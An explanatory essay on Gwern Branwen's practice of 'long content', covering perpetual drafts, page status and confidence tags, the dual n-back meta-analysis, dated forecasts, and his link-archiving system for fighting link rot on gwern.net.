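# Gwern's "long content": writing pages meant to last and be revised for decades

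## What Gwern means by long content, and the argument for it

Long content is writing that an author keeps at one web address and revises for decades, so that it improves or becomes more interesting over time. The term comes from Gwern Branwen, the pseudonym of an American freelance writer and researcher. On the home page of gwern.net, Gwern lists the site's main subjects as AI, psychology and statistics. Its best-known pages cover darknet markets, blinded self-experiments and the rapid gains that AI systems make as they grow larger. Many of those systems are language models, which learn to predict text and power today's chatbots. Gwern has long taken part in the rationalist community, the writers and readers around LessWrong and related blogs who care about reasoning well and about the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum, in March 2009, according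 to the EA Forum.

Gwern began editing the English Wikipedia in January 2004, before starting the website and while still at school. His *Wikipedia Résumé* gives a total of more than 95,000 edits. In *About Gwern*, he credits Wikipedia's "inclusionists", editors who preferred keeping articles to deleting them, with the rule that a steady stream of small improvements beats an occasional massive edit. Long content follows the same rule. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he told the podcaster in August 2024 that editing Wikipedia had taught him everything he learned about writing.

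Gwern left Wikipedia partly because other editors had turned against the epigraphs and long quotations he liked, and partly because Wikipedia does not allow original analysis. A writer who plans in decades also needs a site where nobody else can delete the work, and Wikipedia could not offer that. As Gwern put it in the *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, someone can always come along five years later and delete the best article in the world. Editors did delete his chronology of *Star Wars*, and they cut up another article he had been proud of.

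### Three requirements

In *About This Website*, which Gwern's *'personal' directory* dates to 2010, Gwern argues for long content by first criticizing blogs. Most posts find a few readers on one weekday and none afterwards, which Gwern considers a terrible use of the writer's time. Gwern sees the best blogs as rough drafts of something bigger. Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts were the draft of a book of philosophy, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly turned the blog *The Technium* into *What Technology Wants*. The economist Robin Hanson's blog, by contrast, is full of citations and sketched ideas that mostly "never go anywhere". Gwern thinks Hanson's posts on medicine alone would make a fascinating essay, but Hanson has never put them together.

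According to Gwern, the pages on a site built to last should meet three requirements. They have to persist, they have to improve as the author corrects and extends them, and the passage of time should itself make them more valuable.

The first two require somebody to keep the backups and make the edits. The third is stranger, because the author does most of the work once and later events complete it. Gwern explains it with a story from *The Clock of the Long Now*, a book by Stewart Brand, about monks who carved thousands of scriptures into stone for posterity. Gwern jokes that posterity would get far more out of a preserved collection of the monks' faeces, from which researchers could learn about the climate, among other things. The monks preserved what mattered to them, but later people tend to lack the ordinary evidence of a particular time, which nobody can produce afterwards.

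A web writer can do the equivalent with little effort by publishing a dated prediction. Gwern imagines a short, cynical essay forecasting that the politician Al Gore will sell out. Twenty years later, the author returns to check the forecast, and the essay has become more interesting even if nobody has edited it.

That example also shows how long content differs from evergreen content and monographs. "Evergreen content" is the web publisher's term for articles that do not go stale. A good guide to tying knots will be as useful in twenty years as it is now, but no more useful. A monograph tries to set out everything known about one subject. Monographs would benefit from decades of revision, and Gwern counts them as candidates for long content, but the Gore essay is not a monograph. The "long" refers to the span of years and has little to do with word count.

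Gwern is more tentative about the third requirement than the others, and presents it as an idea he is still exploring. Many pages make predictions, openly or by implication, but he says he has no idea how a poem or a short story could. An author also has to track every prediction honestly, including the failures, or the exercise becomes entertainment like political punditry.

### Where the idea comes from, and for whom Gwern writes

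The name echoes the Long Now Foundation, which Brand helped to found and which is building a clock in west Texas to run for 10,000 years, to encourage people to think on long timescales. Gwern applies the idea to one lifetime. Based on actuarial tables, he could expect to live until the 2070s or 2080s, so he asks what a person could write by working on it, however rarely, for the next sixty years.

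Kelly, who is also involved with the clock, answered a similar question from a reader in September 2011. He recommended starting a project that will outlast you, arranging for some of the benefits of current work to come in the future, or making things that get better with age, as a seedling grows into a tree with seedlings of its own. The last suggestion is nearly the same as Gwern's third requirement. Gwern quotes it in a footnote that he must have added some time after starting the page, so the page is itself a small example of the practice it describes.

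Gwern takes the idea that online writing is easily lost from Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Assange's 2006 piece "Self destructing paper" said that writing on the internet survives only if people keep copying it. Writers who rely on a hosted blog, or on the complicated formats of blog software, will lose their work when the maintainers move on. Assange thought this was perhaps no loss for most of what is online, but he also reversed the usual reasoning, writing, "If it can be kept, it might be worth writing."

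Gwern writes for his future self, who will be intelligent and interested but will have forgotten. The pages therefore give the reasons for a decision and everything interesting found along the way, and they do not aim for brevity. Fifteen years later Gwern still described writing for himself "from start to finish", and named as an exception the 2020 essay on AI scaling, which he wrote to wake up people working on AI safety. A future self is a convenient audience for a sixty-year project because the writer does not have to guess what strangers will want in 2070. But a future self is also a lenient reader, and someone who collects notes for years can gather an impressive number of citations in support of a mistake. To guard against this, Gwern recommends Charles Darwin's precaution of writing down contrary facts at once, because Darwin found that he forgot them faster than favourable ones.

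### Never starting and never finishing

The first argument for long content is that a writer who knows the site will still be there in decades is more motivated to begin useful jobs that go undone online because they are too big or too dull. Volunteers rarely stick at such jobs. Gwern cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that fewer than about a fifth of the people who emailed to offer help went on to complete a test assignment and do something useful. Persistence also makes up for some lack of talent, since even a dull person who holds on to every good idea for years may look a little like a genius.

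The remaining problem is procrastination. Gwern thinks half the difficulty is the pain of starting, so the solution is to "never start. Merely have perpetual drafts, which one tweaks from time to time." A perpetual draft is a page that its author makes public early and never declares final.

The part of the argument about survival has some anecdotal support. Gwern wrote several drafts of a story called *Cloud Nine*, lost all of them, and was so discouraged that he gave the project up for years. Some questions also only make sense as long projects. When Gwern began a guide to dual n-back, a memory exercise that could raise IQ according to early research, psychologists were clearly going to need years to settle whether it did.

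The part about starting is less convincing. Elsewhere on the same page, Gwern describes writing as a kind of transcription, in which a paragraph repeats in his head like a catchy tune until he gives in and writes it down. A whole essay may come out in one sitting. Someone who works like this has little trouble starting. He says the painful part is the editing afterwards, when he has to stitch fragments together and add references, and a perpetual draft requires a lot of that kind of upkeep. Gwern also told Patel that his routine additions and fixes were "really not that important", a way of passing the time between sudden bursts of writing. His output may therefore owe less to the method than the About page implies.

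The argument may work better for other people than for Gwern, since most people find small edits easy and long essays hard. In *Publish-first writing*, a post on LessWrong, another writer describes wanting for months to publish there and publishing nothing, while posting 5,788 tweets in the same period. The writer then tried publishing at the first session and writing the piece afterwards, and finished it the next day. One post is weak evidence, though it comes from someone who did have trouble starting.

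The main objection also comes from LessWrong, in the replies to Rauno's question *What are the best blogs that follow the Long Content philosophy?* One commenter argued that people who shelve a project "until it's ready" almost never release it, because they run out of time or die before they finish polishing it. The commenter thought it better to release the work now, so that it reaches other people and someone else can perhaps finish it. Another commenter replied that Gwern holds the same position, except that, like software developers, he never treats a work as finished.

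Gwern says that he puts drafts on his site as soon as they exist, and that he often cannot tell whether a page is done until ten years later, when he notices that he has stopped changing it. Publication is like a software release, followed by bug reports, patches, and another release. If he died tomorrow, his incomplete drafts would already be public.

But the first commenter wanted shipping to get the idea into other people's heads, and a half-built page may never do that, even once it is published. Gwern himself argues rather forcefully for finishing. In the same interview he borrows a model from the physicist William Shockley, who in 1957 treated a scientific paper as a chain of stages, from having the idea to getting through the journal, where failure at any stage means no paper. Gwern says that if one scientist has a 50 percent chance of completing each stage and another has 60 percent,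 the second ends up with ten papers for every one by the first. Over the six stages he lists, the ratio is actually (0.6/0.5)⁶, or about three, and a tenfold gap would need nearly thirteen stages. Small differences do still compound, and Gwern concludes that an unfinished project does not exist for anyone but its creator.

Later in the conversation he told the audience that publishing is not important and that everyone should keep a wiki and add writing to it as they go. One listener tried to reconcile this with his earlier remarks by suggesting that writers share everything and worry about finishing only when the piece is a study. That seems about right, but a perpetual draft only removes the moment when a writer must decide to publish. The earlier stages, where most of the work is, remain as easy to abandon as before. The interview took place at Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley that took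 the opposite approach by requiring participants to write 500 words every day or leave. One participant defended the rule as practice in finishing, and Gwern half agreed because he thought a daily quota cures perfectionism.

Readers also cannot tell when a constantly changing page has changed enough to be worth revisiting. In *Towards Better RSS Feeds*, Gwern explains that he dropped an automatic feed of the site's edits because it was "nothing but noise for readers". His *Changelog* now lists the larger changes each month. That helps, but someone has to write it by hand, and Gwern doubts that anyone has invented a good way to follow a wiki.

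### The hedge

The second argument explains why Gwern would write pages for the 2070s even though he is a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will transform the human condition. Even in the early versions of his thinking, he gave a real probability to a singularity, a change so radical, most likely through AI, that ordinary plans cease to apply. He says one should "think Less Wrong and act Long Now", and admits that the two outlooks give drastically conflicting advice about how to spend one's time. The Long Now's supporters regard their clock and seed banks as insurance in case the future turns out to be surprisingly ordinary, and he regards his pages in the same way. If the inventor Ray Kurzweil is right and the singularity arrives by about 2050, much of the writing will be moot, but Gwern will have the benefits of the singularity. He will still have the writing if the singularity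 disappoints or never comes.

A little algebra shows what this depends on. Let *p* be the probability of a singularity. Suppose an hour spent on the site is worth *v* in an ordinary future and nothing after a singularity, while an hour spent on something else is worth *a* in the ordinary future and *s* if the singularity comes. Writing is the better use of the hour when

(1 − *p*)(*v* − *a*) > *p* × *s*.

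Gwern's version in effect sets *s* to zero, because the singularity's benefits would come however he spends his time. Then *p* drops out, and writing is the better choice whenever *v* is greater than *a*, as long as the singularity isn't certain. So the hedge can make sense even to someone who believes radical change is probable. But it needs the further assumption that nothing a person does beforehand affects how the change turns out, which many people in the rationalist community would deny. Gwern himself had given up this assumption by 2024, when he argued that text published now could influence future AI systems.

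The other weak point is *v*. In the late 2000s Gwern expected human-level AI well past 2050, so the pages had decades to mature, and calling them insurance was a little misleading because he mostly expected the ordinary future. After neural networks broke through in image recognition, around 2012, his estimate moved about two years closer every year. By August 2024 he was using 2028 as a planning date for AGI, meaning AI that can do intellectual work generally as well as people can. If AGI is only four years away, a page that needs twenty years to become interesting is worth much less.

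On his About page, Gwern cites the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who compared old people with younger people newly infected with HIV, at a time when the infection left them about as many years to live as a 65-year-old. Both groups cut back on investing in themselves, which suggests that having few years left, and not just being old, discourages long projects. Gwern meant this to encourage people with sixty years ahead of them, but the finding applies equally to anyone who expects the familiar world to end soon.

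An unsurprising future does not guarantee the benefit either. The clearest example is Gwern's early research on the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. He had counted on his future self being forgetful but still interested. Instead, he burned out on the research, and when he came to understand the series by chance years later, he no longer cared enough to write it up.

So the hedge alone does not justify decades of slow work for a writer who expects AGI within a few years, and Gwern seems to agree. He told Patel that he now tries to take on a project only if it meets one of three conditions: he would enjoy it whatever AI can do; he can do just the human part, such as sketching a proposal, and leave the rest to a later AI; or it records something that nobody has yet written down. This approach is also a hedge, but in the opposite direction. If AGI doesn't arrive on time, he loses little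 by having described a project instead of carrying it out, because he can still do the work himself.

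## How a page grows over the years, and what other writers copied

A page on gwern.net often starts as a scrap too small to publish on its own. When something in a paper, forum or book catches Gwern's attention, he adds it to whichever existing page it suits, as an aside, footnote or appendix. He puts scraps that suit no page on a catch-all page called *Notes*. He adds later finds on the same subject to the first, and once he has enough quotations and citations, he turns them into a separate page.

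Gwern starts other pages out of irritation, when he notices that the web has no good article on a subject or that he is explaining the same thing for the third time. He began the guide to dual n-back because people on the exercise's mailing list kept repeating themselves. Sometimes he compiles an outline from comments on LessWrong, Reddit and chat channels, and adds to it as he remembers more. Old work also makes new work easier. He had to learn meta-analysis, the statistics of pooling many studies into one estimate, to combine the n-back experiments, and he later used it on studies of iodine.

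Each step in a page's growth looks unimpressive on its own. Gwern told Patel that people overestimate his intelligence because they see the result of a decade of small remarks, such as "Huh, another example of that", but never see him making them.

Readers send some of the corrections. In November 2011 Gwern put an anonymous feedback form at the foot of every page, and 754 days later he counted 116 messages, about one for every 25,000 page views. Of these, 34 reported problems or suggested edits, 31 were praise, 22 were questions or requests, and nine were criticism. Many of the corrections were usable, and they ranged from typos to a fault that had broken the whole site's styling. Gwern found that the day's traffic predicted messages better than the passage of time, which had no predictive value. So a page with few visitors will collect few corrections, even if it stays up for years.

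In one of the best exchanges, Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University, who had measured the drug market Silk Road by copying its pages for months, emailed Gwern to say that he was citing inaccurate figures from the first version of Christin's paper. Gwern thanked him and mentioned that he doubted the paper's finding that scams were extremely rare. Christin checked his database and found at least one very large omission of scams. Offers of sustained help were less productive. Several people volunteered to work on the n-back guide, but none did.

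### The labels

Gwern labels each page with a status and a date because the site mixes rough notes with polished essays. The status starts at "notes", which means a collection of links and snippets. A "draft" has some structure and a coherent thesis, "in progress" means a well-developed draft, and "finished" means done unless new material turns up. The date shows when the page last changed in a meaningful way. Gwern first used the file's modification date, but he fixes links and formatting so often that nearly every page looked recent.

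He also ranks each topic's importance from 0 to 10, using a sorting program he wrote. Embryo selection gets a 10, while a poem or a small experiment with a supplement gets a 0 or a 1.

The most unusual label is the confidence tag, which has eight levels: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. Gwern adapted the words from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, a vocabulary for intelligence analysts. Plain records, fiction and emotional writing get the tags "log", "fiction" and "emotional" instead. Gwern sees a low rating as no reason to hold an essay back, because an unlikely idea can be worth examining if the possible benefit is large.

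The tag is less precise than it looks. Gwern says it expresses how well supported an essay is, or how likely its overall ideas are to be right, but a poorly supported essay can still reach a true conclusion. One word also has to cover a whole page, which may be as long as a book. Gwern lists the words without percentages, so a reader can't check whether the ideas he calls "likely" turn out right as often as they should.

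### Four pages and what became of them

The n-back guide is the best test of the method because researchers kept publishing experiments after Gwern had started writing. In dual n-back, a square jumps around a three-by-three grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player signals whenever the position or the letter matches the one *n* turns earlier. Even at *n* = 2, the player must remember six things. In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that healthy young adults who trained on the task improved on an IQ test. Gwern started the guide in March 2009, and in early 2012 he began a meta-analysis that eventually included studies up to 2016.

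Gwern grew more doubtful that dual n-back raises IQ as more studies came in. A blog post, Technoccult's *Dual N-Back FAQ* (2013), described his analysis as finding evidence for only one flaw in the research, the use of passive control groups, whose members do nothing between the first test and the second. That flaw accounted for about half of the IQ gain in some studies. Around that time, Gwern still summed up the evidence as a small-to-medium gain and thought it might be overreaching to dismiss the passive-control studies as junk. His *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis* now answers whether the exercise raises IQ with "Probably not".

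Gwern measures the gain from training as the difference between trained and untrained people's average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which is 15 points on most IQ scales. Over all 74 comparisons the gain is 0.35. Against passive control groups it is 0.49, or about seven IQ points. Against active control groups, whose members trained on some other task, it is 0.14, or about two points, and the margin of error includes zero. Gwern's explanation is that people in passive control groups, who have done nothing and know that nobody expects them to improve, don't try as hard on the second test.

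An effect of 0.14 is also very hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, a simple experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. For 0.14, that is roughly 800 people. Gwern calculates 805, but no group in his table has more than 45.

He also tested several explanations that could have strengthened or weakened the case for the exercise. People who trained for longer did not gain more, and the time limit on the IQ test made no clear difference. Some researchers sent him figures that were missing from their papers. His final "probably not" also rests on a prior judgment, since a century of attempts to raise IQ has almost entirely failed and a new claim of success would need strong evidence.

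Academic work has mostly found the same thing. The Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence* compares three meta-analyses of n-back training, all of which found gains against passive control groups but no evidence of gains against active ones. In *Can we enhance working memory?*, Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) pooled studies of many kinds of computerized training in healthy adults. Across 33 comparisons and 2,729 people, they found an effect of just 0.007 on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also note that some meta-analyses found no significant difference between the two kinds of control group, so not everyone accepts the explanation about effort.

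A small effect remains possible. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.12 from n-back and similar tasks, but the outcomes included processing speed and mathematics as well as intelligence.

So the long project reached a sound answer, but the guide itself has aged less well. Gwern describes the *Dual n-Back FAQ* as a compendium of information up to 2015, and he files later papers, some as late as 2023, in a separate *‘DNB’ directory*. He still writes in the guide's opening that the exercise "may or may not improve your IQ", and he argues at length for the importance of working memory before presenting any of the evidence. Someone who wants the verdict is better off starting with the meta-analysis. Pages that grow for years are prone to this problem because adding new findings is easier than rewriting old paragraphs.

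The notes on *Neon Genesis Evangelion* went much worse. Gwern had been discussing the series since 2004, and he wanted to gather the interviews, reviews and defunct magazines that would settle what fans only half remembered. He predicted that he would finish by 2020. Instead he burned out, and in 2024 he called the work "basically a complete waste", adding that he had hardly used it in any other essay. He was judging it by his own aims. The collection may still help fans who want a source for a claim, which was part of its original purpose.

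*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* is the best example of a page growing over the years. The first versions were about why corporations do not evolve as organisms do, and touched on the economist Ronald Coase's question of why companies plan internally instead of buying and selling everything, if markets work so well. Gwern added neural networks as he read more research on AI systems that learn how to learn, and later saw that pain might fit too.

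The resulting general thesis is that a slow, crude way of learning often produces a faster, smarter one but can never be removed, because nothing else checks the smarter one against reality. For example, the market still bankrupts a company whose clever plans are bad, and pain makes injuries hard to ignore even for a person who can reason about them. The first version discussed only corporations, so an early deadline would have cut off the broader argument.

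Gwern wrote "The Melancholy of Subculture Society" more or less all at once. He had been reading about tennis, video games and internet media when it struck him that online subcultures give people a community while isolating them from the wider society. He has since added links, quotations and examples, but "nothing important". Even so, he says that essays of this kind usually begin with unrelated notes that have bothered him for a long time. Collecting notes slowly may therefore matter even for essays written quickly, while years of revision after publication may matter only for some.

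### Forecasts that have come due

Gwern meant dated predictions to make pages more interesting with age, and a few are now old enough to check. The forecast that the *Evangelion* notes would be finished by 2020 was wrong. For "The Melancholy of Kyon", an essay on where the *Haruhi Suzumiya* novels were heading, he also predicted that a reviewer would accept his theory by 2016 and that the novels would finish by 2015. The novels did not finish, and a new volume came out in 2020.

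Whether that record is as poor as it looks depends on how confident he was. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The penalty for a failed forecast is therefore 0.81 if it was given a 90 percent chance, but only 0.04 if it was given 20 percent. Gwern registered the *Haruhi* predictions on PredictionBook, a site where people attach probabilities to statements, but his About page repeats them without the probabilities, so readers can't score them from that page. The same page gives a chance of less than 20 percent that a short piece about a Silk Road vendor would become "a very interesting essay" within a few years, but that can't be scored either, because the outcome is a matter of taste.

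Public events make better material. Gwern collected or made 219 predictions about the film series *Rebuild of Evangelion*. The series ended in 2021, so a fan could now mark all the predictions about its plot, which may be the best remaining use for the abandoned notes. His analysis of how long Google keeps its products running is also well suited to checking, because a closure has a date. *Design Graveyard*, his account of features he has tried and dropped from the site, records that Google's old Custom Search Engine was, surprisingly, still running in April 2024.

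### One-sided collecting and moving text

Darwin's rule about noting contrary facts was hard to follow in the *Dual n-Back FAQ*, because Gwern had reasons to hope the exercise worked. He did it every day and was writing for a mailing list of enthusiasts. He warns that such a community keeps the people who find value in the practice and loses the rest. He reports no clear benefit to himself, and he gives the null results their own section alongside the positive ones.

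Gwern followed Darwin's rule and put the unfavourable studies on the page, but the rule didn't cover how much weight to give them. He weighted them with a meta-analysis, which applied the same calculation to every study that qualified. He still had to choose which studies qualified, and in the *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis* he admits that he never specified in advance that the training had to get harder as people improved. But he prints the data and much of the statistical output, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

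An essay like the one on evolution has no such safeguard. Gwern says he started watching for the pattern and linked the examples one by one, and an author who looks for a pattern for years will probably find it. A fair test would also need cases where a clever learning system does well without a crude one behind it, and the author has to choose to look for them.

Constant revision also causes a problem for anyone who cites a page, because the text they relied on may change. Gwern keeps the full revision history in git, a program that records changes to files, and readers can see a page's current source text by adding ".md" to its address. Old versions are harder to access. He dropped the feed that showed the exact changes to each page because he considered it noise. According to the *Design Graveyard*, he also took down the public copy of the site's content repository because nobody had contributed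 anything useful, it added work, and he had accidentally broken it with oversized files. The monthly changelog and newsletter are too coarse for some of the feed's former readers.

A reader can therefore learn from the date on a page that something meaningful changed, but not what. For example, part of the evidence for Gwern's earlier, milder verdict on n-back comes from Technoccult, which happened to describe the analysis in 2013. Anyone who cites a gwern.net page for a serious purpose should save a dated copy. Academic papers change too, as Christin's did, but when versions are numbered, two people can at least tell that they have read different texts.

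### Who copied what

Some of what looks like Gwern's influence started with someone else. Gwern says he "stole" the confidence tags from the blogger Muflax, who labelled pages with an "epistemic state". Gwern kept Muflax's tags for logs, fiction and emotional writing, and replaced the others with the scale of probability words.

Many authors on LessWrong now open a post with an "epistemic status" note, in which they describe in their own words how sure they are or how much work they put into the piece. Gwern instead picks from a fixed list, and the phrase "epistemic status" is closer to Muflax's wording than to his. Gwern deserves credit for his version of the label, but his own account is weak evidence that he started the custom.

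A few writers have taken up the idea of long content itself. Rauno says the blogger niplav names it as a direct inspiration. Gavin Leech also uses the term, and says that long content and evergreen content are both meant to last, but long content should also be impressive. He estimates that five hours a week for about twenty years would produce something on the scale of a doctorate. He finds long content very uncommon, perhaps because few people have stable enough goals and interests. A lack of that stability is roughly what went wrong with the *Evangelion* notes.

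Other writers merely work in a similar way. Rauno puts Brian Tomasik, Mariven and Yuxi Liu in the same category because their pages are similar, which doesn't show that they copied anyone. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was the only example Rauno had found outside the rationalist community and its neighbours. There is evidence that Shalizi influenced Gwern, who built *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* partly on Shalizi's comments.

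Most rationalist writers still publish dated posts, and LessWrong's format encourages this. One person who replied to Rauno thought a personal website should combine a blog with a wiki. Subscribers could follow the blog, and the author could revise the wiki pages in any order, as often as necessary.

Gwern once wrote that he did not wish to write a blog, but he now has something close to one. His *Blog Posts* index lists short dated pieces up to June 2026, including some he first published on other sites. It has about two dozen from 2024 and nearly twenty from 2025, compared with three from 2023. Some of the titles are forecasts, such as "Scaling Image Generation Will Work" and "Model Collapse Won't Happen", both from May 2022. A dated post suits a forecast better than a perpetual draft does, because readers can see when the author made the forecast.

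## Keeping the pages and their links alive

A page that lasts for decades is less useful if its sources disappear. Link rot is the gradual failure of web links as the pages they point to vanish or change. In *Archiving URLs*, Gwern estimated how much link rot to expect on gwern.net, which in March 2011 had about 6,800 external links, some 2,200 of them to sites other than Wikipedia. He wanted the links to work until 2070.

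If 3 percent of links die each year, about 17 percent (0.97⁵⁹) survive those 59 years, which leaves about 365 of the 2,200. If half die each year, none survive. Gwern calls 50 percent the more reasonable estimate, but most of the figures he cites are far lower. The bookmarking service Pinboard found 25 percent of its five-year-old links dead, or about 5.6 percent a year. A 2003 experiment found that about one link in 200 died each week, or 23 percent a year.

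In the Pew Research Center's more recent *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, which periodically collects copies of the web, and checked in October 2023 which still existed. Of the pages from 2013, 38 percent were gone. If a constant fraction *r* disappeared each year, leaving 62 percent after ten years, then (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.62, so *r* is about 4.7 percent. At that rate, about 6 percent of links would survive 59 years, or 131 of Gwern's 2,200.

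The rate probably isn't constant, though. Pew Research Center also found that about one in five pages from 2021 had disappeared within two years, which is more than 10 percent a year. At that pace, three of the 2,200 links would last until 2070. Perhaps pages are most likely to disappear when they're new, in which case a link that has survived ten years has better prospects than the average suggests. Or perhaps the web now loses pages faster than it used to. A single round of checks can't show which explanation is right.

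Gwern also assumes that each link fails independently, which gives him a narrow range of 336 to 394 surviving links if 3 percent fail each year. But pages on one site often disappear together, so the real range is wider. In Pew's sample, 9 percent of all the pages were gone because their whole domain had stopped working.

Pew probably undercounted lost pages, because it counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes. This method misses pages whose addresses still load but now show something else. *SemLink* (2026) calls this "semantic drift" and gives parked domains and generic homepages as examples.

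### Repairing links after they break

At first, Gwern dealt with broken links by finding them quickly and replacing them. Once a month, a program followed every link on the site and reported the ones that failed. In September 2010 he released *archiver*, a program that took a list of addresses and submitted each one to public archives for saving. He fed it the links from his own pages and, every hour, his browsing history. When a link died, he could look for the page's new address or link to an archived copy.

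The public archives could not keep up. WebCite, for example, accepted only about one address every 25 seconds, so the queue almost never cleared. Gwern cites Ainsworth and colleagues (2012), who found that archives had copied fewer than 35 percent of common web pages. The nonprofit Internet Archive has run the largest public archive, the Wayback Machine, since 1996. It says its data scientist Sawood Alam found that the Wayback Machine holds roughly 15 percent of the pages missing from Pew's sample.

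An archived copy may also look complete when it isn't. Gwern once copied a defunct website, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, from the Wayback Machine, where it seemed to work perfectly. He then discovered that the archived version was still loading its files from the original developer's storage account. He saved the files, but a few years later they might have been gone.

The monthly check missed sites that redirected every dead address to their homepage without reporting an error. Repairs were also slow. Around 2019, Gwern was searching for a hard-to-find page and waiting for the Wayback Machine to load when he realized he could have saved the page himself in half a minute while it was still online.

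### Following one link through the new system

In February 2020 Gwern switched to preemptive local archiving, saving his own copy of each linked page while the link still works. When the software builds the site, it finds any new links and logs the date. Each linked page is due for copying after a delay, currently 60 days. The software handles at most 12 links per build, to spread out the work.

Gwern's script *linkArchive.sh* (2020) then contacts the magazine's server and stops if the server returns a "not found" or "forbidden" error. Otherwise it runs SingleFile, a tool that opens the article in a browser, waits for the images to load, and saves everything in one file. This file is the snapshot, a copy of the page as it stood on that date. If the link leads to a PDF, the script downloads it instead and makes the text searchable.

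The script names the snapshot with a hash, a fixed-length string of letters and digits computed from the article's address. The same address always gives the same hash, so the software can find the copy without turning a messy web address into a file name.

The script discards tiny files and obvious error pages, then opens the original and the copy in a browser for Gwern to compare. If the copy is bad, he may strip out advertisements and try again, find another address for the article, or add the site to a skip list. He says this takes 10 to 60 seconds per page, and he checks about ten a day. When the site is next built, the software points the link to the copy and keeps the original address in the page's code.

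Accounts of the 60-day delay conflict. Gwern describes a waiting period, which he cut from 120 days to 90 and then 60 because paywalls kept going up and sites kept going offline before he could copy them. But the unofficial *Codebase Documentation for gwern.net*, on its page about *LinkArchive.hs*, the program that manages the queue, quotes a line of code that makes a link due only while it is *less* than 60 days old, so older links would drop out of the queue.

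The quoted line does mean that, but it conflicts with the writer's own instructions. To force a new copy at once, the writer recommends setting the date on which the software first saw the link to day zero, which falls in 1858 in this dating system. A link that old would be due immediately under Gwern's rule but never under the quoted one. The writer drafted the documentation with AI agents from the code of February 8, 2026, and warns that it is "by no means authoritative". Gwern's version is more likely to be right, since shortening the period would save more pages only if the period is a wait. If the quoted line is accurate, the program may have a bug that leaves older links without copies.

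### When copying everything pays

Gwern argues that an author should archive everything from the start if repairing a link is more than two or three times as hard as archiving it, and he thinks it definitely is. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. Let *c* be the cost of copying a page, *r* the cost of repairing a dead link, and *q* the chance that the link dies while the author still needs it. Copying costs *c* every time, and waiting costs *q* × *r* on average, so copying is cheaper when

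*r*/*c* > 1/*q*.

Gwern's threshold of two to three therefore corresponds to losing between a third and a half of links. At Pew's average of 4.7 percent a year, losses reach a third after about eight and a half years and a half after about fourteen and a half. Over 59 years nearly every link dies, so copying everything is worthwhile even if repairing a link costs only slightly more than copying one. But someone who needs a page for only two years, and expects to lose a fifth of the links in that time, should copy everything only if repair costs more than five times as much as copying. The method suits a site built to last for decades much better than a news blog. The calculation also leaves out links that nobody can repair, and including them would favor copying even more.

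By March 9, 2023, the system covered 14,352 links and took up 47 gigabytes. Checking that many snapshots is dull work that would take 40 to 240 hours at Gwern's speed, or a few minutes a day over three years.

The archiving system skips about 800 patterns of web address, according to the documentation of *LinkArchive.hs*. These include Wikipedia, because it is stable; sites that require a login; and video sites such as YouTube, because a snapshot can't capture them.

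### Snapshots that grew too large

SingleFile puts everything a page needs into one file, which can be very large. The homepage of one research project had 0.6 megabytes of HTML, but its snapshot was 485 megabytes, and readers had to download the whole file before they could see any of the page. Gwern could split a snapshot into many smaller files, but these are harder to store and pass on.

In January 2026, Gwern noticed that the game designer Brian Moriarty's website had gone down, and he wanted to host two of Moriarty's lectures. One was 286 megabytes because the page included audio recordings. In response, Gwern and Said Achmiz, who wrote the front end of Gwern's site, created a new file format called *Gwtar*. A Gwtar file starts with a short script, followed by the page and all its images and recordings. The script stops the browser from downloading the rest of the file, then fetches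 only the parts the reader needs. The file can also include extra data for repairing damage.

For security reasons, browsers block the requests made by a Gwtar file's script when someone opens the file from their own disk. Gwern accepts this limitation because a short command converts the file back into ordinary HTML. But someone who finds a Gwtar file in 2070 will probably try to open it first, and may not know about the command.

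### Protecting the pages themselves

Gwern's own writing is much easier to preserve. He writes in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses simple marks for headings and links and opens in any text editor. Software turns the text into a static site, a website of ready-made files that needs no database or program on the server to produce its pages. On the About page, Gwern also recommends free software, open formats and as few external dependencies as possible.

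The site's hosting history is some evidence that this works. Gwern moved the site from a small hosting company to Amazon's storage service in 2012, and to a rented server in 2020. He left Amazon because it charged for every gigabyte readers downloaded, and his bill had passed $120 in one month of 2019. The server cost about $50 a month with no cap on traffic, so he could also host snapshots much more freely.

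Git holds the site's revision history, protects against corrupted files, and makes the collection easier to copy. Gwern backs up his files to a hard drive and sends a selection to a cloud storage company. He used to burn the important folders to DVD about twice a year, but they outgrew the discs. He would like to return to optical discs because he doubts magnetic storage will last for many decades.

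The last protection is the site's licence, CC-0, which puts Gwern's work in the public domain so that anyone can copy it without asking. One of his reasons for choosing it is the librarians' principle that lots of copies keep stuff safe. Almost anyone could store all the writing, which in November 2022 came to more than 4.38 million words but only about 31 megabytes, while the whole site exceeded 72 gigabytes. But the licence doesn't require anyone to keep a copy, and Gwern has removed the public repository that made copying easiest.

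### What could still fail

A static site will keep working for as long as somebody pays for the server, but nobody else is likely to check ten snapshots a day if Gwern stops. Because of Achmiz's role, the site does not depend entirely on one person's knowledge. Even so, a successor would inherit a great deal of custom software in several programming languages, and its repository had recorded more than 5,807 changes by November 2022. This complexity is hard to reconcile with Gwern's advice to keep things simple. However, a successor could abandon the software and convert the Markdown with another tool, which would lose the special features but keep the text.

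The snapshots are more vulnerable. Gwern expects the site to disappear eventually and hopes other people will rehost the archives he displays openly. But he tells search engines and other bots to stay out of the folder of automatic snapshots, partly because the owners of the original pages might object. That makes it less likely that anyone else will have copies when the site disappears.

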